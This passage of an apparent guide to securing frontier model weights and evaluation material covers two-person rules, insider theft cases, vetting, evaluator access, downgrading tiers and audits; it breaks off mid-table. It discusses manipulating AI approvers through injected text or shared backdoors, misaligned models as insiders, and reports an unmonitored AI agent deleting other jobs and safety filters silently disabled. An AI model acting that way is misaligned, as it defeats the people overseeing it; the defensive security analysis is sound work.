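If all 200 people can act alone, the weights are at risk if any one of them decides to steal them. Cutting the group to ten reduces that risk by a factor of about 18. Keeping all 200 but requiring two to act together reduces it by a factor of about ten, and doing both reduces it by a factor of about 4,000. The last figure depends heavily on the guess about p, each person's chance of becoming a thief. If p were 1%, the risk of two thieves among ten people would be 0.4%, almost a hundred times higher than under the original guess.

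A more important error in the calculation is the assumption that the two people would be compromised independently. An intelligence service that has recruited one employee can ask which colleagues are in debt or unhappy, which makes the second recruit easier to find. A government can threaten the relatives of several employees in the same week. A hacker who takes over two people's computers may be able to send both approvals even if both people are honest. An approver who handles 40 requests a day and has never seen a bad one will probably stop reading them.

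Let q be the chance that someone who has turned thief gets a second approval, whether by recruiting, threatening or fooling a colleague or by stealing a login. The yearly risk is then roughly

[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × q

With ten people and colleagues approving 5% of bad requests (q = 5%), the risk is 0.05%, about 11 times the figure in the table. If colleagues approve half of all bad requests, the risk is 0.5%, so requiring a second approval only halves it. Outsiders who steal both logins add to these risks.

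A developer can measure part of q by planting requests that approvers ought to refuse. If Fernhill plants 20 requests with a wrong destination and its custodians approve four, that suggests they approve 20% of such requests, although with so few tests the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. The custodians had also been approving routine access to logs, and Fernhill now sends those requests to other staff. STIG Viewer (2013), which republishes US military security guidance, similarly recommends reserving dual authorization for specific functions, because waiting for a second approval causes delay.

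NIST suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. Training ten more custodians for the rotation would roughly quadruple the chance that the pool includes two thieves, so it is better to vary the pairings within a small group.

### Real insiders

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. Prosecutors put the number of files at over 500 at one stage and over 1,000 at another.

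During that year a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 Ding founded another company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors allege Ding told Google about neither the offer nor the company, and had an intern use Ding's badge to make Ding appear to be in the office. According to Tweak.dk's *Tidligere Google-ingeniør tiltalt for tyveri af AI-hemmeligheder*, Google became suspicious only in December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload. Google took Ding's laptop the day before Ding planned to resign.

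In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. He must then serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

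The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went unnoticed for a year and a half, so a well-organized theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

A two-person rule would have been hard to apply to Ding's files. Engineers open design documents all day, and nobody could approve every access. Google could have required a second person's approval for sending such documents outside the company, but only if its software recognised them. Weights are easier to protect this way because few people have a good reason to export them. Screening Ding in 2019 would not have helped, since the thefts began three years later.

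Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps* describes two brothers who worked for Opexus, a contractor to the US government. Background screening should have found a past conviction that was public. Minutes into a meeting to dismiss them, one brother used a still-active account to delete an estimated 33 to 96 federal databases. A two-person rule might have been useless if it let one brother approve the other's requests, so approval software should check for family ties and reporting lines. The company should also have closed the accounts before the meeting.

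Contractors count as insiders too, so a developer that counts only its own employees will underestimate n. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, discusses a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorized people reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

Anthropic said in 2023 that it was introducing two-party control, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorization among the safeguards for its models' weights. The company did not promise that this would stop every insider. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the policy then in force, which put "sophisticated insider risk" out of scope and defined it to include anyone who could request temporary access to systems that process the weights. A two-person rule is mainly meant to restrain these people.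 Anthropic has since revised the policy.

### The five sensitivity levels

The SL5 draft goes further by assigning sensitivity levels to staff positions. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse it.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits; rescreening every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
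| SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Dual authorization, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Interviews, intensive monitoring; rescreening every 13 months | Special rules for weight custodians, restrictions after leaving |

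At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in the dual authorization of any operation on the weights. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and even they may not be there alone. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and equipment suppliers, needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time, and the company has to log what they do.

The entry rule makes it hard to limit how many people hold the top level. Researchers on the protected network work inside Red Zones, so a developer with 200 such researchers must either clear them all to SenL-5 or escort them all day. Clearing them all works only if most are allowed to enter the zone without any power over the weights.

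Rescreening is also only slightly more frequent at the highest level. If someone decides to steal at a random moment, their next check is on average six and a half months away at SenL-5 and nine months away at SenL-1. Thiergart and colleagues rely on continuous monitoring between checks, and rescreen people early if it raises an alarm.

It is less clear whether the levels also apply to data. Thiergart and colleagues assign the levels to positions and leave the detailed definitions to a separate SenL Framework Document. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later working version of one control, applies them to people according to their access. But in January 2026 a contributor to the framework, luiscosio, apparently the Luis Cosio who co-wrote the draft, described SenL on the forum Hacker News as a way to label assets such as weights, training data and evaluation sets, and said the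 label would determine access, logging and two-person rules.

The descriptions are consistent if a position's level depends on the most sensitive asset its holder can access. But the standard labels only positions, so a developer that follows it still has to choose tiers for its evaluation sets.

### What a private company can find out

At every level, employees fill in a disclosure form based on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use, which don't include intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against the most capable states. Under the later version of their screening control, the developer can either use the SenL system on its own or arrange for the government to investigate its staff. The task force considers government vetting stronger but thinks it may need new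 legal authority.

AI companies may get some government help with vetting. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 mentioned such help and directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies.

State law limits how companies can vet their staff. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written consent and let the person ask for a copy of the report. A witness told the US Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it is about. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive details and give the company only a recommendation. That would protect the government's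 sources, but an employee who lost a job because of mistaken identity would have no way to find the mistake. Any such arrangement needs an independent reviewer who can see the file.

Monitoring causes a different kind of error, which is flagging honest staff. If thieves are as rare as in the calculation above, even a system that caught every thief and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest staff each year would flag about ten innocent people for each thief. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), from the US government laboratory PNNL, examines AI monitoring at nuclear sites. Such monitoring could run around the clock and find patterns that people miss, but there is little data on real insiders to build it with. An alert is therefore a reason to investigate someone, but is rarely enough to justify firing them.

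NIST says personnel records can provide useful warnings, since disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues sometimes come before an insider crime. It also warns that using these records could seriously affect privacy. At an AI developer, a researcher who keeps complaining that a model is unsafe may look like a disgruntled employee. Fernhill keeps complaints made through its whistleblowing channel away from the insider-threat team, and monitors staff closely only on systems that hold restricted material.

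### Nationality

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone and ended its own foreign staff's access to them. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

A permanent rule of this kind would have serious drawbacks. Just Security cites an estimate that, in 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad. It recommends judging people mainly by their contacts and conduct, and matching the depth of the check to their access. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would get a closer review, and the few who can move raw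 weights would get the closest review.

US arms-export rules already contain a version of this test. In certain cases, an organisation can give foreign employees access to controlled technical data after screening them for "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to particular countries or business ties there. But companies can't always ignore nationality, because under the same rules the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security accepts that developers may have to keep some employees out of tests designed to produce weapons-related answers.

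Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. Ding, a Chinese citizen, became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, and American export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons. A ban based on those rules would have shut out many honest researchers and left Ding's access unchanged.

### Delay and emergencies

A two-person rule can be dangerous when someone must act immediately. In older text, which Tenable reproduces, NIST said organisations do not require dual authorization when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. In the current version, NIST only asks them to consider that risk. The change makes sense for model weights, because a thief could invent an emergency to get past the second approver.

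At Fernhill, the number of people an operation requires depends on what it does. One person may cut the enclave's link, suspend an account or stop the model, because doing so wrongly causes an outage that colleagues can reverse. Exporting weights, restoring access and deleting backups require two people, even during an attack. Two of the ten custodians must be on call at all times, so each is on call one week in five. The custodians complained about this, and Fernhill pays them extra instead of adding more custodians, because a larger pool would be less safe.

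### Whether an AI agent can approve

Fernhill's operations team proposed an AI agent as the second approver at night. An agent would read every request in full and answer in seconds, which would reduce the delay and the careless approvals. But NIST's text refers to two authorized "individuals", and a company that counted a program as one of them would be interpreting the control loosely.

A bigger problem is that the approver may not be independent of the requester. Engineers increasingly let AI agents prepare their requests, and if the approver runs on the same model, the same trick or hidden backdoor may work on both. The request could also contain text written to manipulate the approver, and a model might have to decide whether its own weights can be exported.

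*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that an AI model with goals its developers didn't intend can pose an insider risk functionally indistinguishable from that of human staff, and that government policies on insiders don't yet cover it. One reason may be that the two fields have little contact. According to *I’m Sorry Dave* (2025), most personnel security specialists were not thinking about AI insiders, and most AI experts were not thinking about insider risk. Thiergart and colleagues do count misaligned models as an insider threat, but leave specific defences to later versions of their standard.

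Fernhill lets the agent block a request but never approve one, because a mistaken approval could lead to the loss of the weights, whereas a mistaken refusal causes a delay of a few hours. Custodians also have to touch a hardware key to sign, so that an assistant program running under a custodian's account can't approve a request on its own. In early trials, custodians tended to sign whatever the agent had passed, so the software now shows them the agent's comments only after they have recorded their own decision.

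## Sharing, releasing and downgrading top-tier material

Fernhill's two-person rule controls who can send a copy of the weights out of the enclave, but not what the recipient does with it. A developer also shares top-tier material in other ways, such as giving outside evaluators a login or running its model in another company's data centre. Each time material crosses the boundary, somebody has to take responsibility for the decision, state the purpose of sharing, set an expiry date and record what went to whom.

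The expiry date is a safeguard in case someone forgets to end access that is no longer needed. A login can stop working on that date unless its owner renews it. An expiry date on a file is much weaker, because the recipient has to delete the file and the developer usually can't check that they did. Developers should therefore hand over copies only when they can't provide temporary access instead.

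### Access for outside evaluators

Charnock and colleagues divide what an outside evaluator needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Prompts and answers | The system prompt, a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
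| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also the probability of each next word, some internal activity, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | The share of training data on hazardous subjects, how often the safety filters fail | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 ("white-box") | All internal activity, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets | Full internal test reports, transcripts of attacks | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

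Giving evaluators deeper access to a model makes their tests more accurate but reveals more about the model. For example, an evaluator who can see word probabilities can measure an ability more precisely than by counting right answers, but can also work out details of the model's architecture.

The names of the access levels can be misleading. Black-box access may include a helpful-only model with its filters switched off, which a dishonest evaluator could use to plan a cyberattack. A developer can give white-box access without handing over the weights, by letting the evaluator send instructions to software on the developer's servers and get back only the results.

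The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough time to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. A longer period takes more of the developer's staff time, and the model may change so much before release that the version tested differs from the one the public gets.

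The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to the Code's wording, but their interpretation has no official standing.

### RUSI's proposals

Hurel and colleagues, who rated evaluation data among the least risky things to share, rated access to the model itself in the same way. The table gives some of their ratings:

| Risk | Sending prompts | Reading the model's internals | Changing the model's internals |
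|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Getting past the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the job | Medium | Not rated | High |

They consider the ability to change a model the riskiest kind of access. Evaluators may still need it, because fine-tuning is one of the best ways to find out what a thief could make the model do. A developer can reduce the risk by letting evaluators alter a separate copy on the developer's own servers, then deleting that copy. The lack of a rating for read access that outlasts the job looks like a gap, because someone whose login was never revoked and can still read the weights may be able to copy them.

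The study proposes that developers be responsible for the technical controls, including logins that expire, hardware security keys and environments that block exports, and that developers and evaluators share responsibility for the contracts and most of the procedures. These procedures include checking the evaluator's own security before it gets access, destroying data at the end and telling the developer about any dangerous ability within a set number of hours. No international standard for such access existed when the study came out in May 2026.

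### When both sides have secrets

Developers won't send their weights to an evaluator, so the evaluator has to enter its private questions into software that runs on the developer's computers. The developer could then keep the questions and train on them. None of RUSI's controls is specifically meant to stop a developer from reading an evaluator's questions.

| Arrangement | How it protects the weights | How it protects the questions | Main drawback |
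|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | They stay on the developer's servers | Only by contract | A stolen login works from anywhere |
| Work on the developer's site | They stay on the servers, and staff escort the visitors | Mostly by contract | Slow, and few evaluators can take part |
| Protected hardware | Neither side can read what the other puts in | Neither side can read what the other puts in | Not yet practical for large tests |

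Remote access is enough for most tests if the contract prohibits the developer from storing the prompts and the evaluator keeps the reference answers and grading code on its own computers. The developer could still learn the questions, but not how the evaluator grades the answers.

Working at the developer's site suits evaluators who study a model's internals. It protects the weights more than the evaluation questions, because evaluators still type the questions into the developer's machines.

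Confidential computing solves both problems by running a program on protected hardware. Each side encrypts its material and releases the key only after attestation shows which program is running. The program then outputs only the agreed results, such as a set of scores. Charnock and colleagues note that current versions need everyone to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably have to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. Evaluators who receive only scores also can't check the transcripts for mistakes.

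Until the hardware improves, evaluators should assume that a developer may have seen any question they have used remotely, and should save their best questions for the most important decisions.

### Who holds the keys in the cloud

A developer that rents computers from a cloud company stores its weights on that company's machines. The developer encrypts the weights, but the protection depends on who can use the key.

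In the simplest arrangement, the cloud company creates and manages the encryption key, so it can also decrypt the weights. Alternatively, the developer sets the rules for a key that stays in the cloud company's key service. The developer can withdraw permission at any time but has to trust the company's equipment to enforce the rules. A more cautious developer keeps the key in its own device elsewhere, and the cloud company has to send that device a request to unlock the data. If the device fails, new servers can't load the model.

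Holding the encryption key protects stored copies and lets the developer stop new servers from starting. Unless the machine uses confidential computing, it doesn't protect a running model against the cloud company's administrators.

The developer gives up more control when a cloud company sells the model to its own customers. Amazon's Bedrock service copies the developer's model into accounts that Amazon runs and the developer can't enter. This keeps customers' prompts away from the developer, but it makes Amazon a custodian of the weights. Only the contract then obliges the cloud company to follow the rules of the developer's tier, so it should specify who at the company can reach the weights, whether one person can do so alone, and when the company must delete them. The Weight Custody Manifest is an attempt to enforce some of these terms with software.

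### Early access for the US government

Under the executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to give the government access to a covered frontier model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the public may wait longer. The order, published in the Federal Register, also lets developers ask whether an unfinished model qualifies and work with the government to choose the partners. Access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

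The 30-day window is a compromise between time for review and the pace of model releases. It had been 90 days, according to R&D World (2026), which cites a count showing that the median gap between a leading developer's frontier models fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 in early 2026. A 90-day review would often have continued after the next model was ready. The order's 30-day maximum is close to the European Code's 20 business days, which is a minimum.

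The order doesn't specify whether "access" means a login or a copy of the weights. If an agency ran its classified test through a company's ordinary service, the test questions would end up on unclassified computers. If it took a copy of the weights instead, they could be stolen from the agency as well as from the company.

The framework that fills in the details may settle this, but it was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration finished it in August, and the official who confirmed this gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The National Security Agency has a key role and wants access to all AI models, but its deputy director did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Outsiders therefore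 can't judge how well the agencies protect what they receive.

They may not see any results either. By November the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American companies' open-weight models are exempt from the US government's review of frontier models. If so, the government is reviewing models that a company could still withdraw, but not open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

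The order states that it doesn't authorize compulsory licences for new models. The government keeps its other powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the president signed the order.

### Export controls on weights and on access

The department had first tried to control the weights themselves. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in closely allied countries. The rule did not cover weights that anyone could download, or closed models weaker than the best downloadable ones. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

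The action of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, controlled access to the models. Customers reached them over the internet, so giving access to a foreign user, even one inside the United States, could require a licence although no weights had crossed a border. Khawam (2026) treats the legal basis for calling this an export as a separate question in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

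| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 action |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Weights of closed models above a computing threshold | Access to two named models |
| Form | General regulation | Directive to one company |
| What happened | The department announced its withdrawal before companies had to comply | The department lifted it after 18 days |

A developer can prepare for another such order by recording which countries its business customers are in and testing whether it can cut off some of them without cutting off the rest. Fernhill did both but decided not to ask every user for proof of nationality, because it would have collected millions of passports for an order that might never come.

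The episode also makes it harder to tell how voluntary the testing programme is. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, describes how the president had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Courts later blocked one of the government's designations of the company and upheld another. A developer that depends on government contracts or export permission may not feel free to refuse early access.

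Export controls stop being useful once somebody publishes the weights. US export rules generally exempt published information, and even where they do not, requiring a licence cannot recover copies that people have already made.

### Publishing weights, and the steps before it

A model's release-day tests can also go out of date. Other people will fine-tune the weights and give the model better tools, so it may be able to do things in two years that it couldn't do when the developer tested it. A company that runs its own model can respond by adding safeguards or switching it off.

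Licence terms don't reliably prevent misuse of open models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it. The paper also discusses safeguards built into the weights, such as "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but considers them too immature to rely on. It proposes widening access in stages as evidence of safety accumulates, rather than choosing between open and closed release.

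| Stage | What outsiders get | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | Answers from the model | Yes, except for answers already given |
| Sandbox | A place to run experiments on the model, without the raw weights | Yes, except for results already taken out |
| Verified download | A copy of the weights, for approved researchers | Only if every recipient cooperates |
| Publication | A copy for anyone | No |

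Anthropic used the first stage for Claude Mythos in April 2026, which gave defenders much of the benefit before the model was public. R&D World reports that about 50 partners got access, and that one of them, Mozilla, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox with the model's help.

Weights shared at the third stage can easily become public. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Özcan and colleagues point to medical databases that screen researchers before sharing records, but one careless recipient can make a model public permanently. A developer should offer a verified download only if it could accept the weights becoming public.

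### Tests for lowering a tier

Moving weights from the top tier to the next one down is less drastic than publishing them, since the developer can raise the tier again if nobody has stolen a copy in the meantime. Both decisions can follow the same steps, with stricter evidence for publication:

1. The owner proposes the new tier and explains who needs the change.
2. Testers compare the model with the best downloadable one on each dangerous ability, after fine-tuning both models for that ability. OpenAI ran tests of this kind before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025.
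3. Engineers try to extract private text from the weights, and check whether attacks developed on them also work on newer models.
4. Somebody outside the owner's team argues against the change.
5. Two people sign the decision. The record lists every copy it affects and the date of the next review.

In the second step, a small test can find no difference between two models simply because it is small. The developer should instead calculate how much better the old model could plausibly be. If the old model succeeds in a proportion p₁ of n₁ attempts and the open model in a proportion p₂ of n₂, an approximate upper limit is

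U = (p₁ − p₂) + 1.64 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If the old model's true advantage were larger than U, a test would give a result this favourable only about 5% of the time. The developer chooses an acceptable margin before testing and lowers the tier only if U is below that margin.

### Fernhill's two-year-old model

Fernhill released its previous main model in December 2024. Only three customers still use it, and several universities have asked for the weights, so the head of research proposed publishing them. Fernhill set the margin at 5 percentage points (all the figures are only an illustration):

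| Test | Old model | Best open model | Upper limit on the old model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, 400 questions | 61% | 66% | 0.6 points |
| Short hacking tasks, 300 each | 48% | 57% | Below zero |
| Simulated network attack, 20 runs each | 45% | 40% | 31 points |

The old model passed the first two tests. The third had too few runs to support any conclusion, so Fernhill paid for 500 more runs of each model. Over all 520 runs, the old model succeeded 36% of the time and the open model 41%, which brought the upper limit down to about zero.

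Fernhill's testers then used the old weights to write 200 attack prompts, and 14 of them also worked on the current main model. Only three of the 200 prompts they wrote using the best open model worked. The two Fernhill models had learned to refuse from many of the same examples and shared some of the same weaknesses. The old model was no longer dangerous by itself, but a thief could have used it to prepare attacks on the current model, which was dangerous.

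The security team wanted to keep the old weights restricted while the current model was in service. The head of research replied that, by that reasoning, no model could ever leave the top tier, because each one resembles its successor. Fernhill trained the current model to resist the 14 prompts and had the testers start again. This time four of 200 new prompts worked, about as many as with the open model, and Fernhill downgraded the old weights to confidential.

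Fernhill decided against publishing the weights. The testers had also recovered 31 private email addresses from the model, which Fernhill had trained before it began removing such details from conversations. The head of research didn't think 31 addresses justified denying universities a useful model, and offered to train the model to withhold them. But anyone with the weights could undo that training, and the people whose addresses were recovered had never agreed to publication. Fernhill gave the universities access in a sandbox and will reconsider publication in a year.

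### Keeping and destroying retired material

When the last three customers leave, Fernhill will have to decide what to do with a model nobody uses. A retired model can help investigators explain an old incident, and researchers may want to rerun an old safety test on it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists.

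Storing a terabyte is cheap, so the main cost of keeping a model is protecting it. Fernhill keeps two encrypted copies on offline drives at different sites and splits the key among five custodians. It uses the inventory to find and delete everything else, including checkpoints, compressed versions and copies that researchers took to other clusters.

Deleting a file normally removes only the computer's record of where it is, so someone could still recover the contents. NIST's guidance on erasing storage media, SP 800-88, describes three stronger methods. "Clear" overwrites the data, which defeats ordinary recovery software. "Purge" also defeats laboratory techniques and can include destroying the encryption key. "Destroy" also makes the drive unusable. Fernhill purges drives it will reuse inside the enclave and destroys any that would otherwise leave it.

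Evaluators and cloud companies also have to delete their copies. They usually send a certificate of deletion, but the developer can rarely verify more than that somebody signed it.

Old test sets need a different rule, because a published safety claim may depend on them. Fernhill keeps the questions, answers and grading code for as long as any model it tested with them is in service, and for three years afterwards, in case someone challenges the result. Hazardous answers don't become safer with age, so Fernhill destroys them after the three years and keeps only the method, the scores and the report of the specialists who checked the answers.

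## Checking practice against laws, company commitments and outside assessments

A "restricted" label or a certificate of deletion is only a record, and doesn't prove that anyone restricted or deleted the material. To find out whether a developer enforces its labels, an auditor has to compare the written rules with what the developer's systems allow, then try to break the rules and see whether anyone notices.

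### What to ask for

The auditor needs the asset inventory, the rule for turning ratings into tiers, and the written reasons for a few difficult decisions. Records from routine work are more revealing. These include permission lists exported from the storage systems, approval requests and their outcomes, daily records of outgoing data, and reports on past incidents. The auditor should watch someone export them, because a spreadsheet prepared for the audit shows only what the security team believes.

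The 262 controls in RAND's SL3 set make a good checklist for protecting model weights, but they don't cover the theft of attack prompts or test answers. Someone using the checklist can also miss a server that isn't in the inventory.

An assessor can find signs of trouble in the records before running any tests. If a custodian has approved 400 requests and refused none, the custodian may not be reading them. Temporary exceptions that somebody renews every month have become, in effect, the policy. If no asset in the inventory has changed tier for two years, probably nobody is reviewing the tiers.

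### Comparing permission with use

An access review compares three lists: the people who should have access, the accounts that do have it, and the accounts that have used it. In Fernhill's audit, whose figures are all illustrative, the inventory named 22 people who could open the main model's weights, but the storage system gave access to 35 accounts. Of the 13 extra accounts, nine belonged to programs, three to employees who had changed teams, and one to a contractor who had left in June.

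The contractor's account was the most embarrassing discovery, but one of the programs, a backup tool, was more dangerous. It read the weights every night, as intended, but four engineers outside the enclave team could edit its code. Any of them could have changed it to make a second copy. An access review therefore has to include everyone who can change a program that has access, even if they have no access themselves.

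### Trying to move a file

For the transfer test, the auditor creates a dummy file with the format and label of real weights but filled with random numbers, then tries to get it out by every available route. Using real weights could cause the loss the test is meant to prevent. Two executives know about the exercise and can stop it, but the staff who answer alarms are not told.

Fernhill's auditor tried 24 routes for getting files out, and the controls blocked 21. One file got out after a script compressed it and dropped its label. Another went to a software supplier inside an automatic crash report. The third left on a drive approved for a different file, because the copying program checked the drive's serial number but not the file's checksum.

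Fernhill's head of security wanted to report that the controls had stopped 88% of attempts. The auditor refused, because a thief needs only one open route and can try all 24. The report instead describes each failure, how long the gap had existed, and whether the repair worked when the auditor tried the same route again.

The auditor also timed the response to a test program that sent unexplained data through the enclave's link. The alarm sounded after two minutes, but nobody cut the link for another 45. At Fernhill's cap of 0.8 megabits a second, about 280 megabytes could leave in those 47 minutes, which is a tiny part of the weights but enough to hold every attack prompt Fernhill has ever written.

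An intrusion exercise tests the defences together. Fernhill hired a team of hackers, gave them one employee's laptop and let them spend six weeks trying to reach a marked file in the enclave. They failed, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five failures in a row would still be consistent with an attacker success rate of 45%. The figure also applies only to attackers like the hired team, and six weeks of work by a commercial firm is very weak evidence of what an intelligence service could do.

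### Searching for stray copies

Checking a random sample of files is a poor way to look for stray copies of the weights. If a fraction f of the files are stray copies, a sample of n files misses them all with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose 20 of the two million files on Fernhill's research computers are stray copies. A sample of 10,000 files would miss all of them about 90% of the time, so software has to search every file.

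Checksums find only exact copies. To find altered ones, the software can also list very large files and check whether the numbers inside them are arranged in blocks the size of a model's layers. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so blocks of numbers from a fine-tuned copy should still correlate strongly with the original. The software can't recognise an encrypted copy, so the auditor has to ask the owners of large encrypted files what they contain. Adapters and keys are too small for this search to find and need a separate one.

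The search at Fernhill found a compressed copy of the main model that had been on an ordinary research cluster for four months. A conversion script had written it without a label. Fernhill had a rule that unlabelled files take the tier of the job that produced them, but nobody had set up the storage system to apply it.

For evaluation material, the auditor searches shared folders, chat messages and training sets for canary strings and distinctive phrases from the test questions. The search tool needs a copy of those phrases, so it has to be a restricted system too.

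### Checks that were off without anyone noticing

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes several rules that did not work in practice. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security findings, the company's outside contractors used its models for nearly a year without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges in that time. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the empty log looked like a sign that there was nothing to flag. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, it found no sign of worrying misuse.

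A second failure involved the canary strings and other filters that Anthropic uses to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's admission that the filters had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. Some copies of the transcripts also predated the canary strings.

Reading the policy would not have helped in either case, but a simple routine test might have. Each week, a developer can use every contractor access route to send a harmless prompt that its classifiers should block, and can put a marked document into the training pipeline to see whether the filter removes it. If the model answers the prompt or the document passes the filter, the control is not working, even if the log shows otherwise.

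It also helps to record who discovered each fault, because a developer that mostly learns about its faults from outsiders and accidents has weak monitoring, even if it repairs them quickly. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had obtained a key to its unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out, but the contractors had been able to reach Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. In another case, an unmonitored AI agent on a sensitive computing cluster deleted a large number of other jobs, and rud.is points out that the agent was discovered because of those deletions.

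Anthropic published these failures itself, which most companies don't do, so its record can't be compared fairly with that of a company that has disclosed nothing.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance.

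Under the Code, a developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The suggested measures include encryption, background checks, a register of every device that holds the weights, and limits on the software that can access the weights. A developer may use other measures if they achieve the same aims.

The Code exempts a model from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is reasonable because stealing such a model would give the thief little, but the commitment doesn't say which capabilities to compare. A developer might therefore claim the exemption for a model that is worse than an open model overall but better at hacking. The exemption also removes the Code's protection against tampering, which matters for any model that people rely on, even a weak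 one. The Act's own security duty still applies if the model counts as a systemic risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of security.

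New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. A developer should still check its framework against each statute, because following one state's law doesn't guarantee compliance with another's.

| Rule | Status | Model weights | Evaluation material | Deadline for reporting |
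|---|---|---|---|---|
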